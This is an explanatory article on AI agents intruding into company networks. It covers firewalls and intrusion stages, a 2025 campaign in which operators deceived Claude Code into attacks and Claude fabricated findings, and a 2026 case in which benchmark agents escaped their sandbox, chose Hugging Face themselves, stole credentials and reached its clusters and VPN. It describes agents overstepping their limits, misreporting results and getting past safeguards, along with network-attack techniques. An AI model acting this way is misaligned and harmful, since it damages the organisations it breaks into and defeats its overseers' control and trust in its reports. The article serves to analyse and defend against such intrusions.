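# AI agents breaking into company networks from outside and acting as insiders

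## Firewalls, outsiders and insiders

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so it can act over many steps. With the right tools, an agent can search a company's systems for weaknesses, break in over the internet, and then use the accounts and machines it finds there much as a human intruder would. In 2025 and 2026, agents broke into the networks of real organisations, some directed by human attackers and others during tests and tasks set by AI developers. Researchers have also measured these abilities on simulated networks.

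Accounts of these events often confuse two questions, whether an agent can get in from outside and what it can do once it is inside. To separate them, readers need some knowledge of what divides outside from inside, which in most organisations begins with a firewall.

### What a firewall checks

A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network connections according to rules. Organisations usually put one at the perimeter, the boundary between their own network and the internet. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, compares firewalls by how much of the traffic they examine. Data crosses a network in small packets, each carrying the addresses of the machines sending and receiving it. A packet usually also carries a port number, which identifies a service on the receiving machine, such as a web or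 mail server. The simplest kind of firewall, a packet filter, checks only the addresses, port number and direction of travel against its rules.

Most firewalls also keep track of connections. When a machine inside the network opens a connection to one outside, the firewall records the connection in a table and lets through replies that match it. If an attacker forges a packet to look like a reply, the firewall drops it unless it matches a connection in the table.

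More elaborate firewalls read the content as well. They can reject an email with a program attached, or a login attempt with a thousand-character username. A web application firewall does this in front of a web server. But a lot of traffic is encrypted, and a firewall can't inspect its content without decrypting it. Some products decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again; others have to pass it or block it unread. In 2009, Scarfone and Hoffman noted that threats had moved from addresses and ports to applications, and that firewalls had become less effective as a result.

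The layout of the network also affects what a firewall can stop. A company with a public website has to let strangers reach it, so it often puts the web server in a publicly reachable zone called a DMZ (short for "demilitarised zone"). The internet can reach machines in the zone, but traffic from the zone to the rest of the company still has to go through the firewall. Staff who work elsewhere can connect through a virtual private network, or VPN. Software on an employee's laptop makes an encrypted connection to a gateway at the edge of the company's network, and once the employee proves who they are, the laptop can reach internal systems. A company can also divide its internal network into segments with firewalls between them. Scarfone and Hoffman give the example of an accounts department whose database nobody else in the company can reach. Without internal firewalls, an attack from one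 inside machine on another may never cross a firewall.

### Three rules and what they let through

Take a company with a public web server, a VPN and an internal database of customers and payments. Customers log in to the website to look at their orders, so the web server has to query the database, and so do the accounts staff. The firewall has three rules:

- Inbound: anyone on the internet may connect to the web server on its web port and to the VPN gateway on its VPN port.
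- Database: only the web server and the computers of accounts staff may connect to the database. Accounts staff who come in through the VPN have the same access as at their desks.
- Outbound: any machine inside may open a connection to any internet address on the usual web ports.

The firewall blocks whatever these rules do not allow. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend this policy, "deny by default", for traffic in both directions. They observe, however, that most organisations are looser about outgoing connections because their staff use so many outside services. The outbound rule above is similarly loose.

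Under these rules, anyone who wants the data has to use an allowed route. An attacker on the internet cannot connect directly to the database. They also cannot reach the web server through the port its administrators use, because the inbound rule opens only the web port. Neither a marketing assistant's laptop nor a visitor on the guest wireless network can reach the database.

An attacker who has an accounts clerk's password can use it to log in to the VPN. The inbound rule permits the connection so that clerks can work from home, and the gateway accepts the password because it is correct. Under the database rule, the attacker's computer now has the clerk's access. Nothing has malfunctioned, because a password is a credential, something that proves an identity to a system, and it works for whoever types it. The company can make this harder by requiring a second proof of identity, such as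 a code from a phone, or by refusing laptops without up-to-date security software. Attackers have found ways round the second proof. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the 2025 investigations by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes groups that target IT help desks with voice calls to get past it. Others steal the tokens and cookies that a system issues after a successful login, which can let them in without logging in themselves.

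An attacker with no password can send the web server a request that triggers a flaw in its software and makes the server run the attacker's instructions. A packet filter lets the request through because the address and port are allowed and the connection opens normally, as a customer's would. The harm comes from how the server's program handles the text of the request. A web application firewall may catch the request if it resembles a known attack, but is less likely to recognize one that uses a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Zero-days are not rare; Kutscher puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically used a flaw about a week before its maker released a patch.

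The attacker now controls the web server, and the database rule allows traffic from that server. The inbound rule would block further orders sent to a new port, so the attacker makes the server open a web connection to a machine the attacker owns, which the outbound rule allows. The firewall records the connection in its table and lets in the replies, which carry the attacker's next instructions. A stricter company would stop its web server from opening connections to the internet, or send all outgoing web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that filters and logs it.

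Attackers use both software flaws and stolen credentials to get in, and lately they have favoured flaws. The 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers November 2024 to October 2025. In that period, flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common first step for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The share of breaches that began with a flaw rose from 20% to 31%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reported, while the share that began with credentials fell to 13%. The 13% counts only the first step, so it understates how much credentials matter. Passwork, which sells password-management software and so has an interest in the point, cites Verizon's broader figure that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. Mandiant's own cases show a similar pattern, with flaws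 at 32% of entries, voice phishing at 11% and, as SecurityWeek adds, stolen credentials at 9%.

### Insider-style compromise

An attacker who obtains the clerk's password or takes over the company's web server has a foothold, meaning an account or machine inside the target that the attacker controls. From there the attacker can make connections that the firewall would block if they came from outside. This is an insider-style compromise, in which an outsider obtains an insider's credentials or network position and uses them.

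Betrayal by an employee differs from an outside break-in because the employee has authorised access. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to do harm with that access, on purpose or not. A clerk who copies the payments database to sell it is a malicious insider. If a stranger uses the clerk's password to do the same, the clerk may have done nothing wrong.

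The line between insider and outsider threats sometimes blurs because one incident can involve both. CISA counts an employee who opens an infected email attachment as an accidental insider threat, and an outsider may then take advantage of that carelessness. It also has a category for collusion, in which an employee helps an outside attacker. For example, a clerk who sells a password betrays the company and gives an outsider an insider's access.

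Companies now also run their own AI agents, which have accounts and permissions and can misbehave. An agent assigned to answer customers' emails might use the access the company gave it to delete records it should have left alone. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, counts such agents as insiders. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, he also says that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from an honest mistake or a hijacked account. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, covers both attacks on an organisation's agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. If an outsider hijacks the email agent and works through its account, that is an insider-style compromise, just as it would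 be with an employee's account.

Whether an agent is an insider or an outsider depends on the organisation. An agent that leaves its developer's systems and enters another company's is an outsider to that company, but it is still the developer's own misbehaving agent.

### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which lists fifteen goals that an intruder may pursue. Five are enough to follow most intrusions:

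- Reconnaissance: gathering information with which to plan the attack.
- Initial access: gaining a first position inside the target's systems.
- Privilege escalation: gaining more rights on a system than the attacker first had.
- Lateral movement: going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation.
- Exfiltration: moving data out of the target's systems.

A 2024 break-in at a US federal agency by human attackers followed most of this list and resembles the example company's troubles. CISA's investigation found that the attackers had scanned one of the agency's public servers and discovered a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing geographic data. The flaw had become public on June 30. On July 11 the attackers gained initial access by using the flaw to run their own code on the server. They scanned the internal network, guessed passwords by brute force and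 tried to escalate their privileges. They moved from the GeoServer machine to a web server and then to a database server. On July 24 they used the same flaw, which the agency still had not patched, to break into another GeoServer machine. CISA did not report any data theft.

The attackers also installed a relay program on the web server and had it connect out to a machine of their own. Through it they reached internal systems that the agency's network restrictions should have kept them out of. One of the outgoing connections used a port that web traffic does not normally use, so the example company's outbound rule would have blocked it. The rule would have allowed the same connection on an ordinary web port.

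The attackers stayed hidden for three weeks, until endpoint protection, software that detects or blocks malicious activity on the machine where it runs, flagged a suspicious file on the database server on July 31. The agency's security operations team, which watches alerts and responds to intrusions, then isolated the machine. Endpoint protection had also raised an alert about the relay program on July 15, but nobody at the agency noticed, and the web server had no such software. Three weeks is fairly long but not extraordinary. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, and in 52% of cases the victim found the first evidence itself.

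Initial access does not guarantee that an attacker can complete the later stages. In an authorised test at another federal organisation, CISA's own team of attackers exploited a known flaw in an unpatched web server and took full control of the surrounding part of the network, but could not move beyond it (CISA, 2024).

### What an AI agent adds

The human attackers of 2024 adjusted as they went. To copy a file onto the database server, they tried several of its built-in tools until one worked. A fixed script can do that only if its programmer foresaw the failure and wrote in an alternative.

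*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, draws the same distinction for systems built on language models. It defines a workflow as a system in which code written in advance sets the path, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. The agent's model receives a goal and writes a command, and the software around it runs the command and returns the output. The model reads the output, including any error messages, and decides what to do next. This loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

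Suppose someone writes a script to exploit a flaw in one version of the example company's web server. The company has installed a newer version, so the attempt fails, and the script stops or goes on to the next company on its list. An agent with the same goal gets the same error, but it can work out from the error that the software is newer and look for a different weakness. It might notice the VPN's login page and search for a password that an employee has left in a public file, without anyone having planned that route. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, attributes the power of such systems to combining reasoning and choice of tools with an ability to recover from errors and keep working towards a goal.

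Agents vary in how much of this they do without a person. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the six cyber agencies' guidance, describes agentic systems as planning, making decisions and acting "without human intervention". Anthropic's looser definition allows agents to pause at checkpoints for a person's judgement. An attacker could likewise let an agent run all night or approve each stage before the next begins.

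Persistence has drawbacks too. Anthropic warns that an agent's errors can compound. If it mistakes a test machine for the real database, every later step may rest on that mistake. Failed attempts also leave traces. At the federal agency, the attackers' repeated attempts to copy a file to the database server set off the alerts that the security team finally acted on.

AI still played only a marginal role in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher describes malicious programs that query a language model while they run, but says Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches came directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures.

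### Where the agent started, and who chose the target

How much a network break-in shows about an AI agent's abilities depends on where the agent started. It may have started on the open internet with no access, with a working password that someone had given it, or on a machine already inside. Security testers call the last arrangement an assumed breach. It is a sensible way to test a company's internal defences, but it doesn't test the perimeter. If an agent starts on the accounts clerk's laptop and copies the payments database, it has shown that it can find and take data from the inside, but not whether it could have got past the inbound rule. An agent that takes over the web server from the internet has shown initial access, but it may still get stuck there, as CISA's team did.

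It also matters who chose the target. A human operator may name the company and leave only the method to the agent, or a researcher may build a network for the agent to attack. The agent may also choose the company itself, because something there would help it finish another task. The break-in could be technically identical in each case, but the remedies differ. When an operator wants a break-in, it helps to keep capable models out of the operator's hands or to train them to refuse. Whoever runs an agent that picks its own target is the first person who has to deal with the problem, by limiting what the agent can reach and noticing when it goes somewhere it shouldn't.

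## State-backed operators using Claude Code against about thirty organisations, 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its product Claude Code to break into other organisations. Claude Code lets Anthropic's language model, Claude, write and run programs. The fullest account of the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, and believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

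The group went after about thirty large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. People chose the targets, unlike in some intrusions in 2026. The group's agents started outside the targets' networks. Anthropic reports "a handful" of successful intrusions, and the Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four, or about one target in eight. Anthropic has not named the victims. It told the newspaper that the US government was not breached, but would not say whether any part of the government had been a target.

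Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attribution, though some of the evidence is private. Logan Graham, who leads the company's research team on dangerous AI capabilities, described some of the evidence at a congressional hearing in December 2025, printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the operators hid behind a sophisticated network, chose the sorts of organisations Chinese state hackers are known to target, and kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. The hours alone are weak evidence, since anyone can keep them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that cyberattacks are complex to trace and that China opposes them. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), uses the more cautious phrase "suspected state-sponsored".

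### The framework

Before attacking anyone, the operators built a framework around Claude Code. It used Claude to divide each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and passed each job to a separate Claude agent. The agents reached ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. The framework gathered the results, tracked each attack's progress and chose the next job accordingly. It kept this record between sessions, so a campaign could stop and resume days later.

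Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that it was the hardest part of the system. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start the agents. The operators also deceived the model about the purpose of the work so that it would carry out attacks that Anthropic trains it to refuse.

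### Getting in

The agents began with reconnaissance of several targets at once. They catalogued each target's internet-facing systems, studied how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses. Anthropic says they did this with almost no human guidance, even when cataloguing hundreds of services.

Next they looked for a weakness that would let them in. Anthropic gives one example, in which an agent found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. Such a flaw helps an attacker get past a firewall because the server may be allowed to reach systems that an outsider cannot, like the customer database in the earlier example.

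The agent researched the flaw, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code would work. It wrote a report for the operator, who read it and approved the break-in. The agent then used the exploit to gain a foothold and started listing the internal systems it could reach, including administrators' login pages. The agent's part took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

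The approval came rather late in this sequence. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude handed over its list of a target's systems and waited for a person to review it before testing them. But in the written example, the first review comes after the agent has tested the flaw against the target. By the time the operator was deciding whether to go in, the target had received a good deal of hostile traffic.

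In this case, an agent gained initial access from the internet. In an earlier case, which Anthropic found in June 2025, an attacker used Claude in intrusions that began with compromised VPNs, so they already had a way into the internal network. People also directed that operation much more closely.

### From a foothold to an insider's access

With the operators' permission, the agents then collected credentials. They queried internal services and took authentication certificates, files that prove a machine's or user's identity, from the settings of systems they had entered. They tried each credential on other systems to learn where it worked and what rights it gave them. They used the working credentials to enter databases, internal programming interfaces, stores of packaged software and logging systems. Anthropic says people reviewed the collected credentials and decided whether the agents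 could enter particularly sensitive systems, but otherwise left the agents to move between systems on their own.

The credentials turned an outside break-in into an insider-style compromise. The software flaw had let the agents operate from one server. With the credentials, they could log in to other systems under identities those systems accepted, where they would otherwise have needed another flaw. A watchful security team might still have noticed one machine trying credentials across the network, but Anthropic does not report whether any victim's team did.

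The agents had the most freedom when working with data. At one technology company they searched databases, extracted records and picked out proprietary information. In Anthropic's second worked example, an agent logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords), and identified the accounts with the most rights. It created a new account so that the attackers could return, then sorted the copied data by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. An operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to send out of the network.

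In Anthropic's sequence of events, the agent downloaded its results to a "local system" before the operator approved anything. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether that system belonged to the attackers. If it did, the data had already left the victim's network and the operator was only deciding what to keep. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, instead treats this step as gathering data in one place before exfiltration. On that reading, the operator's approval would have decided whether the data left.

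Throughout the campaign the agents kept written records of the systems they found, the credentials they collected and the methods that worked, which let one operator take over from another. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tactical" work, such as scanning, breaking in, moving around and sorting data. It puts the human share at 10 to 20% of the total effort. The company inferred this from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, but gives no formula. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham described the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks. Shares of tasks and effort can differ a lot because some tasks take much longer than others.

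Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20% does not seem to be a simple measure of time either. In the two worked examples, the operator's time comes to between 1% and 14% of the total, so Anthropic must be counting other human work as well or measuring something else.

Whatever the unit, the percentage covers only the running of the attacks and leaves out the weeks or months that people may have spent building the framework (Anthropic does not say how long it took). It also gives no extra weight to the most important decisions. In a shorter web version of its report, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, including whether to go from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to move further, and what data to take. An operator could have stopped the intrusion in a few minutes by refusing to approve the break-in, and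 the AI's share of the work up to that point would still have been very high.

Klein described the operation more modestly than the headline percentage suggests. He told CyberScoop that it would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, and that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed a human operator. Graham likewise spoke of a ten-person team managed by one person. The percentage is probably best read as an estimate of how much labour the operators saved while remaining in charge.

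The evidence that a model was doing the work is stronger than the evidence for the exact share it did. At its busiest the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. (Anthropic's web page originally said "thousands of requests per second", and the company corrected it a day later.) An automated scanner could work at that speed too, but Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests it was sifting stolen material rather than explaining things to someone.

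### Invented findings

Claude made mistakes that the operators could not ignore. Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It produced credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not.

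The operators therefore had to check Claude's claims, which took up some of the time that automation had saved. Some errors would have been discovered anyway, since a made-up password fails the first time an agent tries it. It is harder to catch an agent marking a public document as a valuable secret, because a failed login won't reveal the mistake and someone who knows the subject has to read the document. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that such errors were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

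Attackers have since automated some of the checking. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested agents' findings for working access before adding them to a report. A French-speaking activist had agents vet findings from several AI models. Anthropic does not say how well these checks worked, but it describes operations in 2026 that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision.

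### How Anthropic noticed, and what it could see

Anthropic says it detected the campaign itself, and its account mentions no victim's firewall or security team. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company runs several systems to spot misuse of Claude, including classifiers, which are automated filters trained to recognise hacking, and rules that search for patterns associated with known attacks. One of these systems prompted staff to investigate within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

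A provider such as Anthropic can see activity that no single victim can, because the agent's instructions, the commands it writes and the results all pass through the provider's systems. The provider can see one group working on thirty organisations, while each organisation sees only its own share of the traffic, perhaps just a web request followed by some valid logins. The GTG-1002 operators tried to obscure this pattern. Graham said they spread the work over many accounts, so that each piece looked harmless, and hid where their connections came from.

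But Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the operators used Claude. It could not see work they did by hand or with another company's model, or what other teams did with the access they were handed. Much of what it could see inside the victims' networks came through the agents, which tended to exaggerate. Anthropic says that it validated the handful of successful intrusions, but does not say how.

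Anthropic also does not explain why most of the attempts failed. Some targets may have had good firewalls or alert staff, or the agents may have made too many mistakes. Anthropic may also have banned the accounts before the operators could finish. The campaign is therefore very weak evidence of how well perimeter defences work against an agent.

This kind of detection also depends on the attacker using a company's hosted model. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, Anthropic could discover and stop the group only because the group used a proprietary model. Attackers who run an openly available model on their own machines have no provider watching them. Other attackers can hide among a provider's legitimate customers. In 2026, according to Anthropic, the French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month on stolen Claude keys, so the activity blended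 in with the real owners' traffic.

The choice of Claude puzzled Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco. She told CyberScoop that a state group wanting secrecy would more likely build something in-house, and suggested that this one had wanted to be seen. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, thinks the campaign looks more like a research project on how to use AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation. There is little evidence for either suggestion, though Uren's would explain why the group put so much work into a framework that rarely succeeded.

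### The critics' objections

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that other leading AI labs were among the recipients.

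That is a fair answer for those partners, but it did not help other organisations find out whether GTG-1002 had been in their networks. Anthropic included indicators for several new cases in its 2026 report, so it can evidently publish them when it chooses.

Indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy, however, because an address in a victim's log can help show that an intrusion took place, but not whether a person or a model chose the commands. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. She mentioned prompts and code samples as the kind of detail that would help. Anthropic published the two worked examples and a frank description of the errors, but no prompts, code or error rate, so an outsider cannot recalculate the 80 to 90%.

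The MITRE ATT&CK entry on the campaign puts Anthropic's account into standard categories but doesn't confirm it with evidence from a victim. In the entry, the attackers exploited a public-facing application and then used valid accounts, which supports the account of outsiders gaining an insider's access. But all of the techniques listed rest on the same reference and follow Anthropic's report closely, in places almost word for word.

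Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the exchange. The researcher Daniel Card calls the affair a "marketing stunt" in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

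Anthropic has interests here. It sells Claude to cybersecurity companies, and Graham used his testimony to argue for government testing of AI models and for keeping advanced chips from China. But the report also admits things a company would not ordinarily advertise, including that attackers got round its safeguards and that its model made up results, and Graham testified to Congress under oath. None of this replaces an outside investigation, but it makes pure invention hard to believe. Any exaggeration is more likely to be in the description of the attack as "largely executed without human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses a better description, "AI-assisted, partially autonomous".

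Beaumont also said the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees about the techniques. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source scanners, password crackers and similar tools, and Graham testified that it used no fundamentally new methods. Uren argues that this misses the point because the innovation was the framework, which let one person do much more hacking. He seems right, but Beaumont's point is still useful in practice, because a company that could catch human attackers using these tools had a reasonable chance of catching Claude using them, provided it could respond quickly enough.

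The 2026 report gives the best reason to think that GTG-1002 was not a one-off. Anthropic found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, some of them using freely downloadable frameworks. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The French-speaking activist, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. That is a much higher success rate than GTG-1002's, though the targets, mostly political parties, media and similar organisations, may have been easier. Because these findings also come from Anthropic, they do less to address the concern about bias.

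The critics were also right that people still mattered. In the 2026 cases, people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic now warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. Stolen credentials also remained important. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used stolen VPN credentials to enter the network of a North African government technology authority. A person made each of the group's targeting decisions. The group took over the authority's central account server and copied more than 300,000 national identity records.

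## How OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's internal network, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the internal network of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to use. OpenAI had set the agents to work on a hacking test, but nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI only found out a week after the attack ended. The agents picked the target themselves, unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign, where people picked the targets and approved the break-ins.

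Hugging Face and OpenAI have both described the attack in detail. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and from logs it recovered from a machine the agents had used, while OpenAI had its agents' transcripts. The two accounts agree on the main steps, so the evidence for this intrusion is much better than for GTG-1002, where almost all of it comes from Anthropic.

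### From OpenAI's test to the open internet

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment, and on 8 July agents got past the controls meant to keep them offline. At that point they had no access to Hugging Face's internal network and no account on its site.

A customer of the cloud company Modal was running an application for CyberGym, a similar benchmark, and had left it open to the internet without a login. On 9 July the agents took full control of the application's container, a sealed-off space in which a program runs on a shared machine. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform. From the container they could use the internet much more freely, and they then used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face.

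The companies' records of that morning don't fully match. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's timeline has the agents running a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 UTC. OpenAI first recorded their code running in the Modal customer's application about four and a half hours later.

### Tokens that users had left in public

Agents in several of OpenAI's test runs had inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user tokens, strings of characters that programs use instead of passwords, in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The tokens' owners had presumably published them by accident. The agent checked that the accounts could upload files, then posted the tokens to a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

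Hugging Face's site accepted the tokens because they were genuine, just as the VPN gateway in the earlier example accepted the accounts clerk's password. The tokens were much less useful than the password, though, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account in a few minutes and get most of the same access, including the ability to upload datasets. The agents apparently had trouble getting accounts the usual way. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers of the data that the agents left on public websites, found that the agents tried to build programs to solve the CAPTCHA puzzles that stop bots from signing up.

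On 26 May, OpenAI agents in a separate research run found six exposed tokens and used one to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

### A dataset that Hugging Face's own machines opened

The agents got from the public site to the internal network by uploading datasets. When someone asks to preview a dataset on Hugging Face, a program called a "worker" opens the file, even if a stranger uploaded it, and returns the first rows. The workers run inside the company's production network, which runs its live service, and they have their own credentials.

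Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to external files. When the agent requested a preview, a worker followed the reference to files on its own disk and returned their contents as if they were rows of data. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the agent obtained the worker's secrets, tokens and source code this way.

The worker was allowed to read its own files and the agent was allowed to ask for a preview, but the system didn't check whether the requester had any right to the files the worker was reading. Security engineers call a program that an outsider can misuse this way a "confused deputy", because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

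So far the agents could only read files on a worker. At 16:07 UTC, about eleven and a half hours later, an agent ran its own command on a worker for the first time, which gave the agents a foothold inside the perimeter. They used a different flaw, a template injection, in which a program treats text from a user as instructions to carry out. Here the text was part of a dataset's configuration. The source code the agents had already copied probably helped them find this second flaw, though neither company says so.

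Hugging Face first described both flaws as ways of running code. According to its later timeline and OpenAI's report, the first flaw only disclosed files. This correction affects estimates of the agents' speed, because OpenAI's figure of "under 13 hours" for the next part of the attack starts when their code first ran, not when the first secrets leaked that morning.

The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. To control them, an agent wrote a program that checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results there. The hijacked web server in the earlier example had to contact a machine the attacker owned, but these workers could get instructions from Hugging Face's own site, where they routinely fetch datasets.

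### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, groups of machines that a program called Kubernetes manages as a single pool. Kubernetes can give each piece of software in a cluster an identity, called a service account, with a credential to prove it. The cloud provider also issues temporary credentials to software running on its machines. Both systems grant credentials based on where a program runs, not who wrote it, so once the agents' code was running on a worker, it could collect and use the worker's credentials.

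One agent obtained a worker's temporary machine credentials and used them to read information about that machine. The system blocked the agent when it tried to list the rest of the cluster or open the secrets stored there.

Another agent used its worker's access to enter a program with special privileges, and from there took full control of the production machine the program ran on. Then, shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a worker's service account to read a stored credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that credential it could list about 54 clusters and other destinations the tool connected to, and see inside one cluster as an administrator would.

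OpenAI calls this access both "administrator-equivalent" and read-only, which seems to mean that the agent could see what an administrator sees but had not shown that it could change anything. Early on 12 July, other agents showed that they could make changes by starting their own programs in two more connected clusters. One of those programs had access to all the files on the machine that ran it. OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters.

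The agents got further than CISA's test team had because a worker could read a credential that gave access to far more than the worker's job required. The access tool accepted the credential because it was valid and the request came from inside the network.

The clusters also stored credentials for many other systems. Over 11 and 12 July the agents collected keys and passwords for Hugging Face's production databases, cloud accounts, source code, staff messaging and VPN, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services.

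The agents forged at least one credential. Hugging Face's storage service accepts tokens that carry the company's digital signature, and the agents had stolen the material used to make those signatures. On 12 July, one agent signed its own token and used it to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

### Joining the company's VPN

On the evening of 11 July, the agents found a key to Hugging Face's corporate VPN among a cluster's stored secrets. Almost 27 hours later, at 22:59 UTC on 12 July, they used it to enrol the Modal customer's container in the VPN, which gave the container the same network position as one of the company's own machines.

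The VPN let it in because the key was genuine. Keys of this kind are usually meant to let a machine join without a person logging in, so the VPN probably did not require a second proof of identity.

The agents had already been running code inside Hugging Face for more than a day when they joined its VPN. They had also stolen a key to the company's source code repositories, but the repositories could be reached only from certain parts of the network. The VPN let them use the key from a permitted part. Within two hours they had downloaded private source code. According to OpenAI, they took four private repositories in total.

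By this stage the agents had an insider's credentials and network position. On 13 July they used them to change a private repository and open a draft proposal to alter the company's code. Hugging Face's automated system for testing such proposals ran what the agents had submitted, which sent out a signal to show that it had worked. The proposal never became part of the product, and neither company reports that it did any damage.

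### What the agents took and what they left alone

The agents got far into the network but took little customer data. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, they accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some operational records of search queries on the dataset server. The intrusion did not affect other customers' models, datasets, hosted applications or software packages.

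In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and that the software it distributes was clean. Presumably the company meant that the agents had not altered what other people visit the site to download, because the agents did use public datasets on the site to pass instructions and store stolen material. In one case an agent encrypted a private CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

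Hugging Face lost more than its customers did. Besides the source code, the agents obtained working credentials for the company's internal messaging. Swarm traces found that they searched its Slack for information about their own evaluation and ignored a warning from Hugging Face that data they were taking was sensitive.

### How large the attack was

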